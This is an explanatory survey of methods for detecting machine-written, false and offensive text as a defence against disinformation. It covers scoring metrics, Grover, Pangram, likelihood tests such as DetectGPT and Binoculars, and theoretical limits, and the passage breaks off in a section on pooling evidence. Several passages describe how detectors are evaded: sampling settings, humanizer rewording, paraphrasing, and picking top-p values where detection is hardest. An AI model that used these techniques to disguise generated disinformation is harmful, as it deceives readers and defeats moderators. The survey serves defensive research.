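# Detecting fake, biased and offensive machine-generated text as a defence against disinformation

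## What detectors look for and how they are scored

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can now produce fake news stories, slanted reports and abuse cheaply and in bulk. One proposed defence is software that reads a text and flags it for a moderator, an editor or an automatic filter. These programs are loosely called detectors, but they do several different jobs, and a detector that does one of them well may be useless for another.

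The European Commission's *online disinformation* policy page defines disinformation as false or misleading content that people spread to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and that may harm the public. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without meaning harm. The same sentence can therefore be disinformation when a paid operator posts it and misinformation when a trusting relative passes it on. A program that reads only the text cannot tell which it is, but it can look for properties that may accompany disinformation.

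One such property is machine authorship. Machine-generated text here means text that a language model wrote wholly or largely, though "largely" is open to interpretation. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compared the definitions that researchers use and found no consistent one. The broadest covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include an article whose author used a model only to fix the grammar. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, adds harder cases, such as a writer who takes an outline from a model but writes every sentence alone, or one who rebuilds each paragraph of a machine's draft. Developers have to label such cases "human" or "machine" before training a detector. The detector's score then measures how well it reproduces those labels, which may differ from the ones its users would choose.

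### Origin, falsity and offence

Three questions about a text are easy to confuse: whether a machine wrote it, whether it is false, and whether it is biased or offensive. Four invented posts about a fictional county show how the answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

| Text | Machine-written? | False? | Demeaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news site's model turns official results into a report: "Turnout in Ellery County was 61%, up from 54%." The figures are right. | Yes | No | No |
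| A campaign volunteer types: "Polls in Ellery County close at noon today." They close at eight in the evening. | No | Yes | No |
| On an operator's instructions, a model writes: "Heads up, neighbours, the county is shutting the polls at 12 to save money." | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model writes: "A court convicted an immigrant of stealing a bicycle. The vermin got off with a fine." The conviction and the fine are real. | Yes | No | Yes |

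An origin detector estimates whether a machine or a person wrote a text, regardless of what the text says. A perfect one would flag the harmless turnout report and pass the volunteer's lie. A falsity detector estimates whether the claims are false, whoever wrote them, so it should flag both posts about closing times and pass the one about the bicycle thief. That post is accurate but can still do harm, so detecting it requires an offensive-text classifier, which scores text for hate, insult, threat or similar harm. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* framework has a separate category, mal-information, for genuine information shared to cause harm.

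"Biased" has two senses. Text can be biased because it stereotypes or demeans a group, as the bicycle post does, or because it slants a report towards one side. For example, an article on a new bypass that quotes three opponents and no supporters may be accurate and polite throughout, so a program that looks for insults will miss the bias.

Researchers have often confused the question of whether a machine wrote a text with the question of whether the text is false. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, observed that most work on machine-generated fake news had treated any machine-written article as fake. That assumption was arguably reasonable while few honest publishers used the technology, but it fails once news agencies use it for drafting. Confusing the two questions can also spoil a falsity detector during training. In one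 experiment, Su and colleagues trained a detector on real articles that were all machine-written and fake articles that were all human-written. It recognised only 4.41% of machine-written fakes, apparently because it had learned to tell machine from human and little about truth. Studies of human readers risk the same confusion. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, note that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, although a test that offers only "real" and "fake" treats it that way. They gave participants separate sliders for source and authenticity.

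### How a language model chooses its words

Many origin detectors exploit the way language models produce text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the process with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, such as 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program then samples a word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 gives "all", one between 0.44 and 0.77 gives "the", and so on. If the draw gives "all", the program adds it to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text (now 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your" and 0.04 for "our"), and the program draws again. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words, but most tokens in English are roughly whole words.

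*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) describes common ways for whoever runs the model to adjust how it draws words. Temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and that of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02, so the text becomes more predictable. Temperatures above 1 make it less predictable. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.7, only "all" and "the" would remain in the first draw.

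A detector can run the same machinery over a finished text and measure how predictable each word was. The usual summary is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. The result is roughly the number of equally likely words the model had to choose from at each step. With the probabilities above, continuing the opening with "all the" gives a perplexity of 1.7, and "all our" gives 7.5.

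Many detectors rely on human writing being more surprising to a language model than machine text. It often is, but the difference depends on the sampling settings used to generate the machine text. Dubois and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, write from the same prompts under 37 sampling configurations and compared the results with human texts. The machine text had a perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a model) of 4.1 at a temperature of 0.7 and 38.1 at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 14.3 for the human texts.

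### Thresholds and error rates

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that sort items into classes such as "machine" and "human". They give each text a score and flag every text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more of the target texts but also more texts that should not be flagged, and several measures describe this trade-off.

A detector's target depends on its purpose. An origin detector looks for machine-written text, while a falsity detector looks for false claims. The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of target texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-target texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are targets.

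All three figures change with the threshold, sometimes by a lot. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) ranked 15 publicly available detector variants on seven sets of test texts. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector Binoculars had an average rank of 2.6 for precision and 11 for recall. Stowe and Patil then changed only the thresholds, setting each detector's where its false alarm rate was closest to its miss rate. Binoculars now ranked 11.7 for precision and first for recall.

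To avoid depending on one threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the detector scores a random target text above a random non-target text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. However, the AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. For example, a detector could score 5% of human texts above every machine text and the rest below every machine text. Its AUROC would be 0.95, but it would catch no machine text at any threshold strict enough to hold false positives to 1%.

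Large websites need strict thresholds. *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on screening reviews, forums and comment sections, points out that people whose writing is wrongly flagged may lose a review, an account or trust in the platform, and gives 0.1% as an example of a tolerable false positive rate. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, commonly 1%.

### Why rare targets cause trouble

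Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of 1,000,000 posts are machine-written, which makes 20,000 machine-written posts and 980,000 human ones. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 18,000 of the machine-written posts. Because there are so many human posts, it also flags 9,800 of them. Precision is 18,000 out of 27,800, or 65%, so more than a third of the flagged posts were written by people. At a false positive rate of 5%, the number of wrongly flagged posts rises to 49,000 and precision falls to 27%.

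| Detector | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate 90%, false positive rate 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% | 94.9% |
| True positive rate 90%, false positive rate 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% | 98.8% |
| True positive rate 50%, false positive rate 0.1% | 10,000 | 980 | 91% | 98.9% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 98.0% |

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the program classifies correctly, is nearly useless here, because a program that never flags anything scores 98.0%, higher than the detector with 49,000 false alarms. The two stricter detectors differ in accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, even though one raises ten times as many false alarms and the other misses half of the posts it is meant to find.

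The general rule, with b for the base rate (the share of texts that are targets), is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times \text{TPR}}{b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b)\times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Schnell works through a detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are machine-written, a flag is right about 16% of the time; if half are, it is right 95% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a display that reads "98% AI-generated". Most people would take that as the chance that a machine wrote the text. It may be a rescaled score, or the estimated share of sentences that resemble machine writing, and nobody can convert it into the chance that a machine wrote the text without assuming a base rate.

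Test collections often have the opposite imbalance. According to Stowe and Patil, 97.1% of the training texts in RAID, a widely used collection, are machine-written. Papers commonly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With that proportion of machine-written texts, a program that flags every text would get an F1 of 0.985. The AUROC does not depend on the proportion, which is one good reason to report it despite its faults.

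Even a correctly flagged machine-written post may not be disinformation. Suppose a tenth of the machine-written posts in the example were disinformation, and the detector with the 1% false positive rate caught them at the same rate as the others. Then 1,800 of its 27,800 flags, about 6.5%, would be for machine-written disinformation. The remaining flags would be for human-written posts and other machine-written posts.

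### When the texts change

Each of these error rates applies to a particular detector on a particular body of text. Distribution shift is a difference between the texts developers used to train or tune a detector and the texts it is later used on, such as a new model, topic, language or style. Schnell illustrates it with two studies of essays. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from one graduate admissions test, got near-perfect results and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Both findings can be right because the studies tested different detectors on different writing.

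According to *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a threshold that gives 1% false positives on passages of 200 tokens can give a very different rate on passages of 20, partly because the scores of human texts vary more as the texts get shorter. Many social media posts are closer to 20 tokens. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set thresholds for 1% false positives on standard test texts, but found higher rates on control web pages from the same population as the pages under study.

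Sampling settings can do worse damage. Dubois and colleagues saw a detector's AUROC fall from 0.99 to 0.01 under some settings. Guessing would score 0.5, so the detector was ranking the texts almost exactly backwards, with the human ones as more machine-like. Each of the 15 detector variants that Stowe and Patil tested came close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.60 or less, on at least one of the seven test sets. All but one of them reached 0.82 or better on another.

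### Kinds of evidence

Research on detection draws on several kinds of evidence. Mathematical results can set an upper limit on any detector's performance, given how much human and machine writing overlap, but that overlap has to be measured. In benchmark tests, researchers run detectors on texts whose origin, truth or offensiveness they already know and count the errors. These counts are a less reliable guide to performance on texts that differ from the test set, a problem called distribution shift. Experiments with readers can show whether people recognise machine-written text, whether they believe it and what effect a warning label has, though the results may apply only to people who know they are in a study. Investigations of real campaigns show how propagandists use language models, but only in operations that have been discovered.

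## How detectors of machine writing work

There are two main kinds of origin detector. Trained classifiers learn the difference between human and machine writing from thousands or millions of labelled examples. Likelihood tests need little or no training and use an ordinary language model to measure how predictable a text's words are. Both kinds work on finished text from any source, unlike watermarks, which a developer has to add while the model is writing. General-purpose models can also act as detectors when asked how much of a document a machine wrote, as *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) describes.

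### Grover as writer and detector

Grover, the founding example of a trained classifier for fake news, is now mainly of historical interest. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built it to both generate fake news and detect it. In their setup, an adversary generates fake stories that have to convince readers and evade a verifier. The verifier has unlimited real news but few fakes from any particular adversary. Platforms are in much the same position, because they have examples of articles from propaganda sites they have already blocked but almost none from new sites.

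Grover's text generator had the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of the time. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and cost about $25,000 to train on 120 gigabytes of news. Other models could only continue a piece of text, which made them hard to steer. Grover treated an article as five fields (website, date, authors, headline and body) and could generate any of them from the others. Given a website, a date and a headline linking vaccines to autism, it would generate the body, then a fictitious author, then an improved headline.

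Zellers and colleagues paid online workers to rate articles, with 100 articles in each category and three raters per article. Articles from known propaganda sites scored 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, while Grover's versions, written from the same headlines and other details, scored 2.42. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the increase mostly reflects style and is little evidence of whether anyone believed the claims. Grover's imitations of mainstream news were not as good as the real articles.

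To make a detector, Zellers and colleagues took the same network and put a special marker at the end of each article. By the time the network reaches the marker, it has condensed the article x into a list of numbers, h(x). One further layer turns that list into a probability:

$$P(\text{machine}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights w and b, and the network that produces h(x), until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The training set had 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles, and the test set had another 8,000. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. For each pairing, the table gives the accuracy at the sampling setting that made detection hardest.

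| Detector (parameters) | Largest Grover as writer (1.5 billion) | Medium Grover (355 million) | Small Grover (124 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover (1.5 billion) | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover (355 million) | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT (340 million) | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover (124 million) | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 92% accuracy for Grover and 73% for the best other models, although the detailed results put those models at 70.1% at most against the largest Grover. Part of the gap comes from size, since the largest competitor had less than a quarter of the largest Grover's parameters. Grover led GPT-2 by nine points when both had about 350 million parameters. An adversary with a larger model also had an advantage, as the medium Grover detector scored 91.0% against a generator of its own size and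 79.5% against the largest one.

Collecting 5,000 examples from one adversary is also hard. When the detector had only a small number of articles from the largest Grover to train on, it did no better than guessing. Zellers and colleagues then added articles from a weaker Grover to bring the training set up to 5,000. With between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover in that set, accuracy rose to around 78%.

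Grover's labels were "human" and "machine", so it detected a text's origin, although the paper calls the task fake news detection. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that Grover relied mainly on "distributional features rather than evidence", but they still saw the results as a reason to release generators publicly.

### The traces in Grover's text

Zellers and colleagues traced Grover's strong performance at recognising its own writing to two faults, and fixing one tends to cause the other.

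A language model learns to predict the next word after passages that people wrote. When it generates an article, it continues its own words instead. If it samples an unlikely word early on, the context becomes unlike its training text, its next prediction gets worse, and the errors build up. This is known as exposure bias. When Grover sampled without restriction, its articles had a higher perplexity than human ones, and the gap widened as the articles got longer.

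Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely words at each step, keeps the errors down but leaves a different trace. Suppose a person has a probability p of choosing a word from the set that the model would have kept. The chance that the person stays inside that set for n words in a row is then

$$p^n$$

At p = 0.96, the chance that a person uses only words from the model's set of likely words is 1.7% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500 words. This rough calculation treats each choice as independent and assumes that people pick words at the rates the model predicts. But a machine using this setting always stays inside the set, so a detector can identify its text by the complete absence of rare words.

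To detect that unlikely words are missing, a detector must estimate which words the generator excluded based on its own probabilities. Zellers and colleagues explain that another Grover model can do this better than BERT because its probabilities are similar to the generator's, while BERT reads text in both directions and models it differently. This explanation fits their finding that detection was hardest at values of p between about 0.94 and 0.98, where neither the missing words nor exposure bias was a severe problem. An adversary could choose a setting in that range. Training a model on its own predictions might also remove exposure bias, although they noted that this often made models worse at language tasks.

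### Training a commercial classifier

Commercial detectors have kept Grover's basic plan of retraining a language model to output a label, but changed the training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a detector sold by the company Pangram. Pangram started with about 28 million human documents, including reviews, books, news and scientific papers. All of them date from 2021 or earlier, so they are unlikely to include machine-generated text mislabelled as human.

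The machine-written half takes more care. If developers just ask a model for millions of texts, the classifier may learn to recognise the model's usual topics or the length of its answers. This kind of shortcut ruined the falsity detector in Su and colleagues' experiment. Emi and Spero therefore generated a "synthetic mirror" for each human text they used, matched as closely as possible in topic, length and style. For a two-star review of a café, the prompt would ask for a two-star review of the same café in the same number of words. For an essay, the model first suggests a title for the human essay and then writes its own essay under that title. Some prompts also include the human text's opening sentences. The developers delete obvious giveaways, such as an opening line that begins "Sure, here is an essay".

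Most of these pairs turned out to be too easy. Beyond about 40,000 examples of each kind of writing, adding more at random stopped helping, so Emi and Spero went looking for difficult ones:

1. They trained a first classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. They ran it over the full pool of human texts and collected those it wrongly flagged.
3. They generated a mirror for each of those texts, added both versions to the training set and trained a new classifier.
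4. They repeated the process until the new classifier was no better than the last.

Hard negative mining concentrates a detector's training on human writing that looks machine-made, the kind of writing that leads to false accusations. In *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) applied the same idea to machine texts the detector had missed, putting the worst misses back into training along with their human counterparts.

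Even its makers find it hard to say what the resulting classifier responds to. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) describe the 2026 version as a fine-tuned language model that uses no perplexity scores or hand-made features. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed documents and found that human and machine texts moved further apart from layer to layer. Texts also clustered by the family of models that wrote them, such as OpenAI's or Google's, although nobody had given the classifier those labels. The clusters were weaker in one earlier version that was otherwise better than its predecessor, so the classifier does not seem to need them.

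A trained classifier relies on differences between the human texts in its training data and their machine-written counterparts. Those differences can shrink or change when a new model comes out, so Pangram says it retrains within days of major releases. Editing can also blur them. Masrour and colleagues put machine texts through ten "humanizers", services that reword text to evade detection, and a simple classifier applied to the network's activity rated the results as more human. The network still grouped the reworded texts in a separate region, which suggests that its activity contained information about them that was lost when the output was reduced to two labels. Pangram's training data now include machine-edited text, and *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version designed to handle documents that mix human and machine passages. All of this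 information comes from the company itself, and its training set is private.

### Scoring how predictable a text is

Likelihood tests start from a theory of how machine text differs from human text. An early example, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, assumed that most systems produce fluent text by choosing mainly from the likeliest words. Their tool runs a language model over a passage and calculates three things at each position: the probability of the word that actually appears, its rank among all the words the model could have chosen, and the entropy of the model's prediction,

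$$H_i=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i})$$

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary, and x with the subscript "<i" is the text before position i. Entropy is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many words.

GLTR colours the words in a text and leaves a person to judge whether a machine wrote it. A word is green if it is among the 10 that a language model ranks as most likely at that point, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. Machine text tends to be almost entirely green and yellow. In Gehrmann and colleagues' samples, words from outside GPT-2's top 100 appeared about 2.4 times as often in human text as in machine text, even where the model gave another word a high probability.

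Some human writing is very predictable, though, and some machine writing isn't. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed comparing a passage with slightly reworded versions of itself:

$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_j)$$

The score is the log-probability of the passage minus the average log-probability of its rewordings (100 in the main experiments). A second model, T5, makes each rewording by blanking out two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone, then filling the gaps. The program divides the score by the standard deviation of the rewordings' log-probabilities and flags the passage if the result exceeds a threshold.

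Log-probability can be pictured as height in a landscape. A passage that the model wrote tends to sit near the top of a hill, so most small changes lead down. A human passage is more likely to sit on a slope, where some changes lead up and others down. The score approximates how sharply the landscape curves downwards around the passage.

DetectGPT works best with the probabilities of the very model that wrote the text, which some developers don't release. Substitutes work less well. It is also slow, because the scoring model has to read every rewording from beginning to end. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, got rid of the rewordings. Their method leaves the passage as it is and considers, at each position, which other words the model could have put there:

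$$c(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the log-probability expected if the model drew a word at random at each position, given the actual text so far, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual passage is more predictable than these random draws. Computing it takes only one pass through the text. In Bao and colleagues' comparison, the method finished in four minutes a job that took DetectGPT about 22 hours. Machine-written passages typically scored around 3 and human-written ones around 0.

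If one model both proposes and scores the alternatives, −μ is the total entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty. The numerator is then this entropy minus the text's actual surprisal, two quantities that GLTR already displayed separately. Closed models don't provide the full list of probabilities, so *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing part to allow the same calculation.

### Binoculars and the missing prompt

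A detector normally has access to a text but not the prompt that produced it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A sentence combining "capybara" with "black holes" is unremarkable given that request but surprising without it, so a test based on perplexity classifies it as human-written.

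Binoculars uses two closely related models to work out how much surprise the subject matter would cause anyway. The first supplies the predictions p₁ and the second, p₂, does the scoring:

$$B(x)=\frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_2(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_v p_1(v\mid x_{<i})\log p_2(v\mid x_{<i})}$$

The numerator is the logarithm of the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable the actual words are under the second model. The denominator, the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, measures how improbable the first model's predictions at the same positions are under the second model. A strange topic should raise both. A low ratio means that the text is about as predictable as another machine's choices would be, or more so, which suggests a machine wrote it. The capybara passage had an unusually high perplexity, but its ratio was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars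 correctly flagged it as machine-written.

### A worked example

The opening "So long and thanks for" can illustrate all these scores. As before, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all", it gives "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17 and "our" 0.04, and we can treat the remaining 0.02 as belonging to one other word. Suppose one text continues with "all the" and another with "all our".

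Using natural logarithms, the log-probability of "all the" is log 0.44 + log 0.77 = −1.08, that of "all our" is −4.04, and that of "all your" is −2.59. For DetectGPT, the rewordings of each text can be the other two endings from the list. The rewordings of "all the" then average −3.32, so its score is −1.08 + 3.32, or about 2.2. For Fast-DetectGPT, μ is −1.92 and σ is 1.04, so the score is (−1.08 + 1.92) / 1.04, or about 0.8.

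Binoculars needs another model. Suppose this model gives the first four words probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and the second four 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. The ratio's denominator is then 1.07. The numerator is 0.54 for "all the" and 2.02 for "all our".

| Score | "all the" | "all our" | Sign of a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of each word (GLTR) | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | Low ranks |
| DetectGPT, before dividing by the spread | 2.2 | −2.2 | High score |
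| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.8 | −2.0 | High score |
| Binoculars | 0.5 | 1.9 | Low score |

All four point to a machine for "all the" and a person for "all our". Two words are far too few to tell who wrote a text, because a model would sometimes produce "all our" and many people would write "all the".

### Where likelihood tests lose their signal

These tests depend on machine text being more predictable than human text, or more predictable than its alternatives. Dubois and colleagues could defeat a detector by changing only the sampling settings, and the Fast-DetectGPT formula suggests one reason. If the scoring model itself generates the text, with a temperature of 1 and no words excluded, it draws each word exactly according to its probabilities. The log-probability of those words then equals, on average, the μ that Fast-DetectGPT subtracts, so the expected numerator is zero. Human texts in Bao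 and colleagues' data also scored around zero. A score of 3 requires a generation method that favours likely words, such as top-k sampling or a lower temperature.

Detectors can also misclassify human text as machine-written when a model has practically memorised it. Emi and Spero give the example of the Declaration of Independence, which appears in the training data of language models. Its words are therefore highly predictable, so a perplexity test may flag it.

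Prompts remain a problem in spite of Binoculars. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) had a model continue the same human openings with and without an explicit instruction. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did much worse on the instructed texts. The surprise caused by the actual words hardly changed, but the cross-perplexity fell, because the scoring models were either more certain of what came next or more in agreement with each other. Cross-perplexity is the denominator of the Binoculars ratio, so the ratio rose and machine texts moved towards human values. This is a serious weakness because most people use language models by giving them instructions.

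Wang and colleagues' alternative is to follow the entropy along the text and measure how sharply it rises and falls:

$$\text{RelPPR}(x)=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\text{Prom}(t)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H_i}$$

The sum in the numerator runs over the peaks in entropy, and Prom(t), the prominence of a peak, is its height above the surrounding dips. Dividing by the average entropy stops texts from scoring high just because they are generally unpredictable. The theory is that people spread information fairly evenly, while models alternate between predictable stretches and a few words, such as "however", where the text could go several ways. Instructed machine texts had the highest scores and human texts the lowest. The signal would presumably fade if a model or an editor smoothed out the peaks.

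A different weakness is the assumption that raw log-probability is the right thing to measure. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, illustrate it with a language that has only two words, "yes" and "no". Say a machine uses "yes" 51% of the time and people use it 90% of the time. Anyone counting words would soon tell them apart. But the machine's log-probabilities for the two words are nearly identical, at −0.67 and −0.71, so a test that averages log-probabilities sees almost no difference. AdaDetectGPT first passes each log-probability through a function w, which it learns from a collection of human texts:

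$$T_w(x)=\frac{\sum_i\left[w(\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}))-\mathbb{E}\,w(\log p(\tilde{x}_i\mid x_{<i}))\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_i\text{Var}\,w(\log p(\tilde{x}_i\mid x_{<i}))}}$$

Apart from w, this is the Fast-DetectGPT score, where x̃ᵢ is a word the model might have drawn at position i. In the two-word language, w could map the two log-probabilities to 1 and 0, which recovers the full difference of 39 percentage points.

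AdaDetectGPT also sets its threshold using statistical theory instead of trial and error. If the text comes from the scoring model, the distribution of the score approaches a standard normal as the text gets longer, so an operator can choose in advance what share of machine texts to miss. But a website worried about falsely accusing its users would rather fix the false positive rate. The threshold does not set that rate, though the learned function is meant to keep it low and Zhou and colleagues derive bounds for it. The normal approximation also assumes that the operator has the right model and that its sampling was not modified.

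### Reading a model's internal states

Before a language model outputs word probabilities, it represents each token at every layer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Some recent detectors run text through a model with fixed weights and train a small classifier, called a probe, to find signs of machine authorship in the hidden states.

One difficulty is that the hidden states of human and machine texts overlap a good deal. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, try to pull them apart. They add the same list of numbers, a steering vector v, to the hidden states at one middle layer, and the remaining layers carry on from there. They then average the hidden states of the later tokens over the last few layers and scale the result to length one, giving f_v(x). Training on labelled texts finds the steering vector that best separates the two groups, along with the typical direction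 of each group, μ₀ for human and μ₁ for machine text. The score for a new text is

$$S(x)=(\mu_1-\mu_0)\cdot f_v(x)$$

The detector's score is high when the text's direction is closer to that of machine texts. Liang and Li run the detector on a separate set of human texts and set the threshold so that it flags only a chosen share of them.

They also prove a limit on how far the real false positive rate can differ from the rate an operator chooses. With 10,000 human texts for calibration, the limit is about 1.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence. An operator who aims for 1% can therefore be confident only that the real rate is below about 2.4%, though the difference from the target would usually be much smaller. The proof assumes that later human texts resemble the calibration set, so the limit is not guaranteed under distribution shift.

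Rewording is the target of Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing*. Their starting point is that machine text is often an expansion of a short instruction, and that this may remain true after someone rephrases every sentence. The program asks a fixed model to write a title c for the text, then has the model read the text with and without that title and records how much the title helps it predict each word:

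$$S_i=\log p(x_i\mid c,x_{<i})-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

The method also records how well the text predicts the title and the model's attention to the title, meaning how much the model draws on the title's words when processing the text. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, uses these measurements to make the decision. Hao and colleagues do not claim to recover the original prompt. Their signal could weaken when machine-generated text does not stay on one subject, and a person writing to a tight brief, such as a press officer, might produce text that relates to its title in much the same way.

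## What mathematical results say about detectability

A detector can fail because it was badly built or because the text contains too little evidence of who wrote it. Better engineering can fix only the first problem. Researchers have used probability theory to work out how much evidence a text can contain, and the results in two well-known papers from 2023 seem to contradict each other.

### How far apart two sources are

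Schnell pictures human and machine writing as two lotteries, each of which gives every possible text some chance of coming up. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different the lotteries are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same set of texts:

$$\text{TV}=\max_{A}\left|P_M(A)-P_H(A)\right|$$

Here A can be any set of texts, and P_M(A) and P_H(A) are the chances that a machine text and a human text, respectively, fall in it. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. In the yes-or-no language from the AdaDetectGPT example, the TV for one-word texts is 0.90 − 0.51 = 0.39.

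The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Whatever the threshold, its true positive rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by no more than TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, averaged this limit over all false positive rates and got a ceiling for any detector:

$$\text{AUROC}\le \frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

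With a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. Strict thresholds need sources that are very far apart:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts a detector can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Even the best detector usually falls short of the AUROC ceiling. At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, it could reach the ceiling only if a tenth of machine texts and a tenth of human texts were identifiable with certainty and the rest gave no clue to their origin.

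Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better language models write more like humans, because the models learn to imitate human writing. If so, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinks as models improve. This lowers the ceiling on detection, and enough progress would defeat any detector. An adversary could reach that point sooner by training a model to write like one particular group of people.

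The ceiling is a theorem, but no one has proved that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found this idea intuitive but hard to verify, and offered two small tests. First, they invented a language of three-token texts, trained simple neural networks on it and calculated TV exactly. TV fell as the networks got larger. Then they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. There are too many possible texts to calculate TV exactly, so they sorted tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The larger models were again closer to human text. But grouping tokens can hide differences and cannot create them, so the true distance may be much larger than this estimate and may follow a different trend.

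The formula also implies that a detector's high AUROC is evidence of a large TV. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, had GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok rewrite, expand or summarise human texts. Their detector averaged an AUROC above 0.99 on eight kinds of writing, which is possible only if TV is at least about 0.86. On that material, the output of models far better than GPT-2 still differed greatly from human writing. However, an adversary can use other prompts and settings or paraphrase the output. Paraphrasing sharply reduced detection rates in Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments.

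### Adding up evidence from many posts

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied that a moderator often has more than one text to examine. To decide whether a bot runs a Twitter account, for example, the moderator can read everything the account has posted.

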